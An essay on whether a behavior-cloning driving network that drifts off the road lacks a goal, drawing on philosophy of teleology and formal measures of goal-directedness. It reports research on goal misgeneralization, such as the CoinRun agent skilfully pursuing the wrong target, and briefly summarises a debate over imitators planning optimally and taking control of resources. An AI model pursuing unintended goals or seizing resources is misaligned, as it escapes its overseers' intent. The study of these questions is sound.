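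Even the wasp in the popular version is persistent about one outcome, since she brings the cricket back to the entrance every time. She fails only at getting it into the burrow. Keijzer's criticism also matters for clones, because people could easily turn one network's drift off one simulated road into a story about what clones in general can't do.

### The marble in the bowl

Persistence also has the opposite problem, because systems without goals can be persistent too. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a marble in a bowl. The marble reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back after every push that doesn't throw it out. It is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum coming to rest and many other things that settle into equilibrium.

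Nagel saw the difficulty and added a condition, which is roughly that independent variables must control the system. Bedau tries out several readings of this, and each one fails on a slightly odder pendulum:

- If the condition is that at least two independent variables affect the motion, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the band's length.
- If two independent *restoring* forces have to be at work, a steel bob swinging over a magnet qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
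- If the restoring forces also have to be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum drops out, but so does the system of kidneys and muscles that keeps the blood at about 90 percent water. That system was supposed to be a clear case of goal-directedness.

Nagel revised his condition to require that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces come from the way the system is built, and not only from laws of nature. But the marble's balance also depends on how the system is built, since breaking the bowl would destroy it.

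Bedau concludes that adding complexity to a pendulum will never give it a goal. In his view, the marble lacks a goal because its behavior has no value for anyone or anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, or if a surveyor used one to test whether a surface is steady, the same motion would belong to a goal-directed system. This is a reasonable account of the marble, but it isn't much help with clones, because a cloned car that takes people home is useful to them whether it steers toward the lane, like network A, or only matches patterns, like network B.

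Holding the lane on an ordinary road is weak evidence that a clone has a goal, even if drifting off the road is also weak evidence that it lacks one. A driver's log is full of slight deviations followed by slight corrections. A network that fits them smoothly will steer back toward the center from small offsets, much as the marble rolls back to the bottom of the bowl, but it may not recover from offsets larger than those in the log.

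### Goals that a system never reaches

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1963 that the theory cannot account for failure to reach a goal. As Tugby reports the argument, an observer ascribes a goal to a kind of system after watching such systems reach it by various routes and past various obstacles. But people and animals pursue many goals that they seldom or never reach. Something must distinguish a system that always fails to reach its goal from a system that has no goal.

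Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described such a failure in a machine that steers toward a moving light but overshoots, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The lane-keeping rule above does this when $k$ is too large. With $k=2.5$, each step multiplies the offset by $-1.5$, so a car that starts 20 centimeters to the right of center is next 30 to the left, then 45 to the right, then about 68 to the left. The car leaves the road even though every correction is toward the middle of the lane. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare their machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. The patient's hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills, but nobody would infer from this that the patient didn't want to drink.

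One could answer Scheffler's objection by dropping the requirement that the system succeed, but then it becomes unclear which goal the system has. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it fits other goals equally well. Similarly, if a car comes to rest in a field, its path is consistent with trying to stay in the lane and failing, with trying to reach the field, or with having no goal at all.

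A better reply is to look at what the system *would* do. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for anyone who wants to explain goals in terms of behavior, but it runs into counterexamples. If the cat's owner offered salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would lose interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream. A bird of prey that always wounds its prey and never kills it would behave as if wounding were its goal. Adding that the system would reach its goal if nothing got in the way makes the test trivial if "getting in the way" means anything that prevents the outcome, because this is true of every system and every outcome.

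This reply is easy to misapply to a clone. "It would have steered back if its log had included gravel" sounds like the claim about the cat, but in that claim the world changes and the cat stays the same, whereas training on more data would produce a different network. David Lewis, addressing a similar problem about properties such as fragility, proposed that the thing must keep the internal properties that underlie its behavior throughout the imagined test. A test of the existing clone should therefore hold its weights fixed and change its input. For example, one could digitally replace the gravel in the camera image with asphalt while the car stands in the same place, and see whether the network now steers toward the lane.

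Tugby suggests a different lesson from these counterexamples, which is that having a goal may be a real property of some systems, and facts about what they would do may be symptoms of it rather than what it consists in. Tugby doesn't claim to have ruled out every behavioral definition. But if the suggestion is right, a failure to recover is one symptom among several of lacking the goal, and it can have other causes.

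### Prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior, a strategy he called the *intentional stance*. For example, assuming that a chess program wants to protect its queen is often a more practical way to predict its next move than using a description of its code. On this view, having a goal can be a matter of degree.

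MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a number. They start with a utility function $U$, which gives a score to each outcome, and work out how a system that pursued $U$ would act. Because such a system might be more or less competent, they consider every level of expected utility that a policy can reach. At each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the degree of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

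$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s]}}$$

The number $\beta$ expresses competence. At $\beta=0$ the actions are random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy chooses the best action ever more reliably. In tasks with several steps, a value that also takes later decisions into account replaces the expected utility in the exponent. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is then the predictive success of the best-fitting $\beta$, compared with guessing at random among the $|A|$ available actions:

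$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

The score is zero for a policy that acts at random, and it is at most $T\ln|A|$. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same policy.

In their worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility is $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ otherwise. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log probability of its moves under that prediction is $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for random guessing, so its score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

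The expectation in the formula is taken over the states the policy visits, which matters for clones. For example, a car on a test track might repeatedly have to turn either toward the middle of the lane or away from it, with the same utilities as for the mouse. The clone driving it turns toward the middle 95 percent of the time on asphalt but only half the time on gravel. The test engineer decides how many of the decisions take place on gravel, and that choice affects the expectation.

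| Share of decisions on gravel | Turns toward the lane | MEG per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 0.004 |

The network is the same in every row, but it looks strongly directed at the lane on the expert's states and almost aimless on a drive that ends up mostly on gravel. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ only in their first action and so spend their time in different states. In the three-state problem, a score computed on the clone's drives that end in the ditch would cover a different set of states from a score computed on the rest.

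The measure also gives a policy that reliably does the worst possible thing the same score as one that reliably does the best, because the utility function predicts both equally well. If the clone turned away from the lane every time it was on gravel, its score for lane keeping, measured on gravel alone, would be 0.69, higher than its score on asphalt. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give worse-than-random policies a negative score, but they leave this out for simplicity.

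If nobody knows what the system might be pursuing, one can search over many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. When they widened the rewarded region from one square to four, the best policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the reward. The highest score in the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy kept heading for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal described it better than the actual reward did. The same problem arises with a driver who always keeps to the exact center of a wide lane. "Stay at the center" predicts the driver, and any good clone of the driver, better than "stay in the lane," even if the driver would be content anywhere in the lane.

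The search over utility functions also needs limits. If utility functions may refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what that policy does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would reveal little.

Dennett's idea and this formal version differ when a traveller has the right destination but the wrong map. Suppose the traveller wants to reach the station but has a mirror image of the city map, and so turns right at every junction where the station is to the left. On Dennett's idea, we can predict every turn by assuming that the traveller wants to reach the station and trusts the map. MEG ignores the map because it calculates the value of each action from the actual street layout. It would give the traveller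 a high score for the station, but only because it gives the same score to someone trying to avoid the station. If the map were right at half the junctions and wrong at the rest, the score would be zero, even though the destination had not changed. A low score for a drifting clone may therefore mean that it has no goal or that its picture of the road is wrong.

### Adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper contrasts the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the flow of water, but it isn't trying to, and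 it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, and it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and one that goes left gets it with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants the cheese therefore goes right, just like a mouse with a fixed habit of going right. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times out of four, the two probabilities would swap, and only the mouse that wanted the cheese would start going left.

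The mouse can adapt only if it has some way to find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials on the new ice. Kenton and colleagues distinguish this from a change that happens after the mouse has settled on its policy, when it has no chance to adapt. Most drift does not test adaptation in this sense. A car that strays onto the verge is in a new place, but its steering may work just as before. If the gravel does change how the car responds, a network that gets no information about this is like a mouse taking its first step onto new ice, and its failure is little evidence that it lacks a goal.

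The answer also depends on what we count as part of the system. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching it as before, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. The policy's weights are fixed after training, so it generally won't adapt if its environment changes. But the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the policy and its training process together count as an agent.

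Unlike reinforcement learning, behavioral cloning on a fixed log does not adapt when the effects of actions change. If the steering wheel began to work in reverse, the trained network would not adjust, and retraining on the old log would produce the same clone because the cloning loss doesn't depend on what the actions do. The clone would change only if the expert drove the altered car and someone recorded a new log. A system that includes the expert does adapt, but only because the expert would soon learn to turn the wheel the other way.

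The test does not depend on whether the clone drifts. A clone can fail it even if it never leaves the road in a million drives, or if it recovers from every logged drift onto the verge. The exception is a network that receives enough recent history to detect how the car has been responding. Such a network could change its steering during a drive without any change to its weights, and only testing would show whether it does.

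MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, point out that the formal method's result depends on the modeler marking certain variables as "mechanisms," such as the slipperiness of the ice. The method finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes those variables, but finds none in essentially the same model without them. It also gives a yes or no where a degree might be more appropriate. The informal test of changing what the actions do and watching for a response doesn't depend on that choice of variables.

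### Representation

Some philosophers answered Scheffler by appealing to the system's internal states. If the cat has an internal state that represents a mouse, and this state guides its crouching, then its goal is a mouse even if no mouse ever comes. Tugby thinks the main difficulty is that simple systems with goals don't seem to contain literal representations. This is a problem for a theory of all goals, but less of a problem for an account of goals in large neural networks, which have many internal states that might represent something.

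*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a version for machines, in which a system has a goal if one can separate its workings into a goal and a process that optimizes for it. Behavior can't settle whether a system has a goal in this sense. A program that gets through mazes may be searching systematically for the exit or applying good rules of thumb, and on ordinary mazes the two may take the same path. The post leaves open whether rules of thumb alone can reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. If they can't, persistence across many environments is good evidence of an internal goal. If they can, even a very capable system could show that persistence without having an internal goal.

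A thermostat's dial setting is a minimal example of a goal. It stands for a temperature, the device compares that with the temperature of the room, and turning the dial from 20 to 22 degrees makes the heating run longer. The setting counts as a goal only if it affects what the device does. A network that steers a car might have an internal variable that tracks the middle of the lane without affecting the steering, just as a thermometer on the wall tracks the temperature without heating the room. A researcher would therefore want to change the variable artificially and see whether the car heads for the new position from several starting points and on several kinds of road. In related work, researchers have located and altered internal variables that track the board position in a network trained on chess games.

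This test may be hard to apply to a driving clone, because the driver in the log always wanted the same thing. If the target never varies, training does not particularly favor storing it in a separate place where someone could change it, and the aim of staying in the lane could be spread through the whole calculation. Kieto's clone is easier to test because it receives a line of points that marks the lane ahead. One could move the points and see whether the car follows them. If it did, that would show that the car uses the target it receives, but not whether it could find the lane without the points.

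In the representation sense, the traveller with the mirrored map has the goal of reaching the station, no matter how many wrong turns they take. A correct map would be enough to get them there. The same reasoning applies to the planner in the ditch and to network A when it drifts.

Failure is still evidence against a goal in this sense, but its strength depends on what else could have caused the failure. Suppose that 80 percent of networks that represent the lane as a target would fail on unfamiliar gravel because they can't interpret the image, and that 95 percent of networks without such a target would fail. Someone who starts out undecided should then respond to a failure by lowering the probability that the network has the target from 50 to about 46 percent. Now suppose tests have already shown that the network locates the lane correctly from the gravel and predicts how the car will respond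 to the wheel. Perhaps only 10 percent of networks with the target would then fail, and the same failure should lower the probability from 50 to about 10 percent. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The persistence sense requires no such estimate, because a car that doesn't come back from the gravel is, by definition, not persistent over a range that includes the gravel.

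## The argument that a clone that fails to recover has no goal

A driver who slides onto the verge steers back to the road, while a cloned car in the same place often keeps going. The argument from this observation to a missing goal has four steps:

1. If something pushes a system with goal G off its route, the system acts to get back toward G, provided that a way back exists, that it registers where it is, and that it knows what its actions do there.
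2. Clones in off-path states don't act to get back.
3. A way back exists for the clone, the clone registers where it is, and it knows what its actions do there.
4. So the clone lacks G.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is close to a definition for anyone who thinks of a goal as something inside a system that guides its choices. It arguably also needs the condition that no stronger goal interferes, since a cat that wants a mouse may still leave the mousehole for salmon.

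Premise 2 is false of some clones, such as the one Kieto saw recover from large deviations. So the argument can only be about a particular clone that failed in a particular place, and its conclusion doesn't extend to cloning in general.

The argument depends on premise 3. Without it, a failure to recover shows only that the clone lacks at least one of four things: the goal, a way back, a correct reading of its position, or knowledge of what its actions do. Clones have trouble with the last two because the log contains no off-path states. That gap causes the drift and also makes premise 3 doubtful.

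### Three learners in a corridor

A simple example is a straight corridor of five cells, numbered from the left, with the exit in cell 5. A gutter of five cells runs alongside it, one step lower. The only way up from the gutter is a ramp at the far left, from gutter cell 1 to corridor cell 1. Every demonstration shows the expert starting in corridor cell 1 and moving right four times.

Three learners match these demonstrations perfectly:

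- The *copier* is a table that pairs each recorded cell with the recorded move. In any other cell, it uses the entry for the nearest recorded one.
- The *informed planner* has the goal of reaching the exit and a correct map of the corridor and the gutter.
- The *misinformed planner* has the same goal and a correct map of the corridor, but its map puts the ramp at the right-hand end of the gutter. It doesn't revise the map when a move fails.

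Now someone pushes each of them sideways from corridor cell 3 into gutter cell 3.

| Learner | Moves after the push | Where it ends up | After it receives facts about the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Right, right, then right against the end wall | Stuck in gutter cell 5 | Stuck in gutter cell 5 |
| Informed planner | Left, left, up, then right four times | The exit | The exit |
| Misinformed planner | Right, right, then up against the step | Stuck in gutter cell 5 | The exit |

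The copier and the misinformed planner pass through the same cells and get stuck in the same place. Someone who watches only their positions can't tell them apart, although the planner has the expert's goal and the copier has no goal.

The last column shows the results after the agents receive two facts: moving up from gutter cell 1 leads to corridor cell 1, and moving up from gutter cell 5 leads nowhere. Neither fact specifies which move to make, and both would be just as useful to an agent whose goal was to stay in the gutter. Only the misinformed planner improves. The copier can't use the facts because its table lists moves but not their consequences, and the informed planner already knew them.

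The test is fair only if the facts supplied don't reveal which move is right. A recording of the expert walking up the ramp shows the right move as well as its effect, so the copier would improve too. It would be better to supply the effects of every move in the gutter, including the useless ones.

The result would also be harder to interpret for a trained network than for a table. Training the network to predict where moves lead changes weights that may also help choose its actions, so a network without a goal could improve for another reason, such as detecting the gutter more accurately through its camera. A network with the goal might also fail to improve if nothing connects the new predictions to its choice of moves. The result would therefore be good evidence in either direction, but not proof.

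### Checking the third premise

The easiest part of premise 3 to check is whether a way back exists. One can put the expert in the state where the clone failed and see whether the expert recovers. The other two parts concern what the clone has learned, and they can be false of systems that are otherwise very capable.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. It trained by reinforcement learning alongside an expert bot and learned to find the order by following the bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The flip changed the agent's input but not its weights, so if something in those weights represented a goal before the flip, it was still there afterward. The agent's failure to reach the spheres is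 therefore poor evidence that it had no such goal.

People can have the right goal and the wrong idea of what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, using a main engine and two side thrusters. They assume that a player in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

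$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, which represents the player's goal, and $T$ describes the player's beliefs about which state $s'$ the action leads to. $V(s')$ is how well the player expects to do from $s'$, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The usual way to infer a goal from behavior is to assume $T$ matches the real physics and look for $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead set tasks for which they knew $R$, and looked for $T$.

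Their 12 players understood what to do. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means strong agreement, they rated "I understood how to complete the task" 6.42 on average, but "I didn't crash" only 1.17. They appeared to underestimate gravity, and their moves best fit the beliefs of someone playing a slower game. The researchers then added software that replaced each command with the one whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. The software had no access to the player's reward function, yet players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with its help.

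Like the misinformed planner, these players had mistaken beliefs, and correcting for those beliefs was enough to make them more successful. The study was small, though. The software also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, so some of the improvement may have come from a slower craft being easier to fly.

The same study also points to a problem with defending a drifting clone. If nothing limits what the clone might believe, any failure can be excused by saying that it has the goal but is wrong about what its actions do. Reddy and colleagues ran into this problem with a single task, where the belief that every action leads straight to the target could explain any behavior. Their solutions were to use several tasks with the same physics and to favor beliefs close to the real physics.

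Someone who defends a clone this way should likewise have to identify the error in the clone's map and predict something from it. In the corridor, if the misinformed planner has misplaced the ramp on its map, it should keep trying to climb in gutter cell 5. The copier keeps trying to move right in that cell, so distinguishing the two requires a log of attempted moves rather than positions.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make a system's abilities part of the measurement. They define goal-directedness as

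$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the total reward that the system's policy earns, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and the maximum runs over all policies $\pi_c$ with the same relevant abilities as the system. A system that does its best with poor abilities scores 1, even if it fails at the task.

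As an invented example, suppose that a random policy gets from the gravel back to the lane on 5 percent of attempts, and a clone does so on 20 percent. If the clone's perception and knowledge of the car would allow at most 25 percent, its score is $15/20 = 0.75$. If they would allow 85 percent, its score is $15/80$, or about 0.19. The clone fails four times out of five in both cases, but only the second case suggests that it isn't trying to get back.

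The difficult part is finding out what a system's abilities would allow. Everitt and colleagues did this for language models by splitting tasks into parts. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from blocks whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. They first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the towers that this accuracy would allow. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. These models were trained on more than text prediction, so the result isn't about clones, but the same procedure would work for a clone. One would test whether a driving clone can locate the lane from the gravel and predict how the car will respond, then compare its recoveries with what those abilities allow.

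The models that fell short were not aimless either. A clone that passes every check on premise 3 but recovers only some of the time might have the goal weakly, and the four-step argument does not allow for that possibility.

### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on premise 3. Let $F$ be the clone's failure to recover, $G$ the hypothesis that it has the goal, and $N$ the hypothesis that it doesn't. For someone who starts with even odds,

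$$P(N \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid N)}{P(F \mid N) + P(F \mid G)}$$

The figures here, like the failure rates in the earlier gravel example, are invented for illustration. With $P(F \mid N) = 0.95$, a failure raises the probability of no goal to only 0.54 if $P(F \mid G)$ is 0.8. If tests have confirmed the provisos and $P(F \mid G)$ is 0.1, a failure raises it to 0.90.

In most real cases, the provisos have been only partly checked. Let $q$ be the probability that they all hold. If a clone with the goal fails 10 percent of the time when they all hold and 95 percent of the time otherwise, then $P(F \mid G) = 0.95 - 0.85q$.

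| Probability that the provisos hold | Probability that a clone with the goal fails | Probability of no goal after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the provisos certainly fail, the drift is no evidence. Even if they have a 50% chance of holding, the drift moves the probability only to 0.64.

Repeating the test doesn't help much. Ten independent failures at the rates of 0.95 and 0.8 would raise the probability of no goal to about 0.85, but ten failures on the same stretch of gravel are not independent. If a wrong map caused the first failure, it will cause the other nine too, so a single failure after the map has been checked is stronger evidence that the clone has no goal than ten failures before the check.

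*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a calculation of this kind, using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method considers two descriptions of a system's behavior. An *agent* heads for some goal, with occasional random moves. A *device* only reacts to its inputs, which here are its last move and the type of cell in front of it. The method gives the two descriptions even odds at the start, then compares how probable the observed path is under each.

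Langosco and colleagues generated four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. Three kinds took the shortest route to some square, and the method gave each a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. The fourth imitated a policy that had memorized a single route. It started in a random place and moved at random for up to 50 steps. If it crossed the route, it followed it from there. The method gave this kind a probability of 0.07.

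That result doesn't show that real networks that fail to recover have no goal, because the researchers had decided in advance that the memorizing policy would move at random off its route. It shows only that the method can recognize random movement. The margin was also small, since neither description predicted the random path well. The device description gave the path a negative log probability of 69, about the same as guessing among four moves 50 times ($50 \ln 4 \approx 69$), and the agent description gave it 72.

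The calculation has a further gap that matters more for clones. Like MEG, it assumes that agents plan on the true map, so it cannot describe an agent as having the right goal and a wrong map. If we gave it the misinformed planner's path, it could only describe the planner as a device or as an agent heading for some other square, such as the end of the gutter.

A goal can also describe a system well when its mechanism is device-like. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is purely reactive when it plays without search, but describing it as trying to win is far simpler than listing its weights. A clone that only maps pictures to steering angles could therefore still have a goal in the sense that is useful for prediction.

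### What a good imitator would have to contain

Even odds are only a convenient starting point, and researchers disagree about what imitation is likely to produce. Rohin Shah, who later led the work on the upside-down agent, offered imitation learning as an example of how to build a system that acts like an agent without being goal-directed. Wei Dai, a programmer and writer, doubted this. He replied that if the expert pursues a goal, an imitator that generalizes beyond its training seems to need the same sort of computation as the expert, since it's hard to see how else it could predict what the expert would do in new situations. An imitator that couldn't generalize, he added, would seem more like a tool than an agent.

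Dai's main point, that successful generalization indicates a goal, is plausible. But the four-step argument depends on the converse, that failure to generalize indicates the absence of a goal. The misinformed planner gets stuck even though it does the same sort of computation as the expert, with one wrong input. Dai's comment about tools suggests the converse, but he offered it as an impression, without an argument.

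Shah accepted part of the objection. Humans are only partly goal-directed, so a faithful copy of a human would be too. His intuition was also that if his AI assistant pursues X while he does, and switches to Y as soon as he does, then its goal was always whatever he wanted rather than X.

This distinction is reasonable, but it applies to a system that keeps learning from the person it imitates. Shah confirmed that he meant such a system, and agreed that a network trained on demonstrations of X and then left alone would probably keep pursuing X. Most driving clones also stop learning after training. He expected current imitation methods to extrapolate to new situations in some way that the human wouldn't, and thought it impossible to say which way. That is a fair description of drift, but it's compatible with a missing goal, a wrong map or a slightly different goal.

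*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short 2019 post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, makes a case similar to Dai's. Human decisions come partly from planning. If training favors simple explanations and the model is flexible enough, a good way to predict those decisions is to approximate the process that produces them, so a competent imitator should learn an approximate planning process. Krueger worried about how this process might differ from the person's. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the imitator might learn to plan without that limit.

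If Krueger is right, planners with slightly wrong goals or maps should be common among capable clones, and someone who sees a clone drift should start out thinking it more likely that the clone has some goal. But he was quite uncertain about the argument and raised two objections. The human may rely on information that the imitator doesn't have, and so the imitator may find a very different solution. Designers could also choose models that can't easily learn to plan. Both objections apply to many driving clones, which are small networks with less information than the driver had.

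Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to Krueger and others who worry that advanced imitators could be dangerous. They take Krueger to argue that "do X optimally" is often simpler than "do X as a human would," so the imitator learns the optimal version, which may involve taking control of whatever resources would help. They reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense, so the data count heavily against the optimal version. A model capable enough to be dangerous should also be capable enough to distinguish the two. And a model that predicted human planning in most contexts and optimal planning in a few would be oddly cumbersome.

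This is a good objection to the step from planning to optimal planning, but it doesn't affect the claim that matters for drift, which is that a good imitator contains ordinary human planning. Cohen and Hutter accept that a predictor may need to simulate human reasoning about means and ends, which they describe as a bit lazy but of pretty high quality. Their reply is also strongest for large and varied datasets. A few hours of lane keeping may not distinguish a driver's planning from a slightly different kind, and the difference could matter on the gravel.

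In reply to another argument, they point out that a routine that reasons about means and ends needs three inputs: a goal, the available actions, and how those actions affect the world. If the third input is wrong, the routine returns a bad plan for the right goal, as in the misinformed planner. They also note that a routine inside an imitator can produce a plan that nothing carries out, so a clone could contain a planner and still have no goal of its own. It might run the planner only to predict what the driver would do, in which case the planner would need the driver's goal as an input. Whether the clone would then have the driver's goal depends on what "goal" means, but it would return to the lane whenever it predicted that the driver would, and it could read the scene and the car's response correctly.

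Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* provides the best case for the no-goal reading, because the imitator in his example clearly has the ability it fails to use. A human stacks blocks successfully in 95 percent of attempts, in about three seconds each. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot imitating the human can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the human does.

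By many natural definitions, the robot that best imitates the human fails every time, because the human fails 5 percent of the time but never succeeds slowly. For example, if $p$ is the human's distribution over outcomes and $r$ the robot's, the divergence $\sum r \ln(r/p)$ is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ for a robot that always fails and infinite for one that ever succeeds slowly.

Here the robot is able to stack the blocks, so the equivalent of premise 3 holds. It knocks them over anyway because training selected for resemblance, and we can rightly conclude that it lacks the goal of stacking them. But the example depends on how one measures resemblance. The log loss used in cloning corresponds to the divergence in the other direction, $\sum p \ln(p/r)$, which is infinite for both robots because neither ever produces the human's quick success. It therefore doesn't favor the robot that always fails.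 Christiano's example shows that imitation *can* produce failure in a system that is able to succeed, but not that ordinary driving clones drift for this reason.

### Failing with skill

A system can also miss the expert's goal because it is competently pursuing a different one. Suppose a fourth learner in the corridor has a correct map and aims to get as far right as possible. It matches the expert's four moves, and after the push it moves right twice and stops in gutter cell 5, where the copier and the misinformed planner also get stuck. Telling it about the ramp doesn't change what it does, because it is already as far right as it can get. The test with neutral facts can therefore reveal a system that has the expert's goal and a wrong map, but a negative result doesn't show that a system has no goal.

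Langosco and colleagues found a real case of this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, not cloning, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible.

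They also made the wall at the end of the level permeable, to test whether the agent had learned to go to the wall. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. This suggests that "move right" describes its goal better than "reach the wall," and that both describe it better than "get the coin."

The CoinRun agent meets the conditions of premise 3 much better than a drifting car does. The coin is within reach, and the agent shows in level after level that it knows where the obstacles are and what its moves do. Its failure to go for the coin is therefore fairly strong evidence that it lacks the goal of getting the coin. However, it may not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. A second component of the agent estimated how much reward was still to come, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. That could mean that the agent places no value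 on coins, or that it never learned to tell them apart from the rest of the scene.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time, and an agent with the standard training did only 3.63 percent better. That small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava while moving right. Another agent, trained by a different method that let it keep learning in the new levels without reward information, reportedly did go for the coin.

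Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the agent that had to visit the colored spheres. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent moved skillfully past the obstacles and followed the bot, as it had learned to do, even though it could observe that it was losing points. The agent missed the intended goal both times, but only its behavior in the second case supports a claim about which goal it had.

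Shah and colleagues also give an example much closer to cloning. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $x + y - 3$ by first asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, which the samples didn't include. But when there were no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, but one could also say that it copied the form of the dialogue. Their definition fits both descriptions, because it requires only that the behavior be consistent with a goal, not that the model represent one.

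More varied training often reduces these failures. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why, proving that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it minimizes the largest expected *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best possible score. A rare level in which two goals require different behavior has little effect on the average, but it can determine the worst case. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the policies that the theorem describes. The cloning loss is also an average, taken over the states in the log, so it gives no weight to states outside the log.

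The line between wrong goals and poor abilities isn't always sharp. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that propose targets to themselves, estimate whether they can reach them, and then choose one. If such an agent falsely believes it can reach a target, it becomes worse at judging what it can do and more likely to choose a bad target. To an observer, this could look like the wrong goal, even though the error began with a false belief about what the agent could reach.

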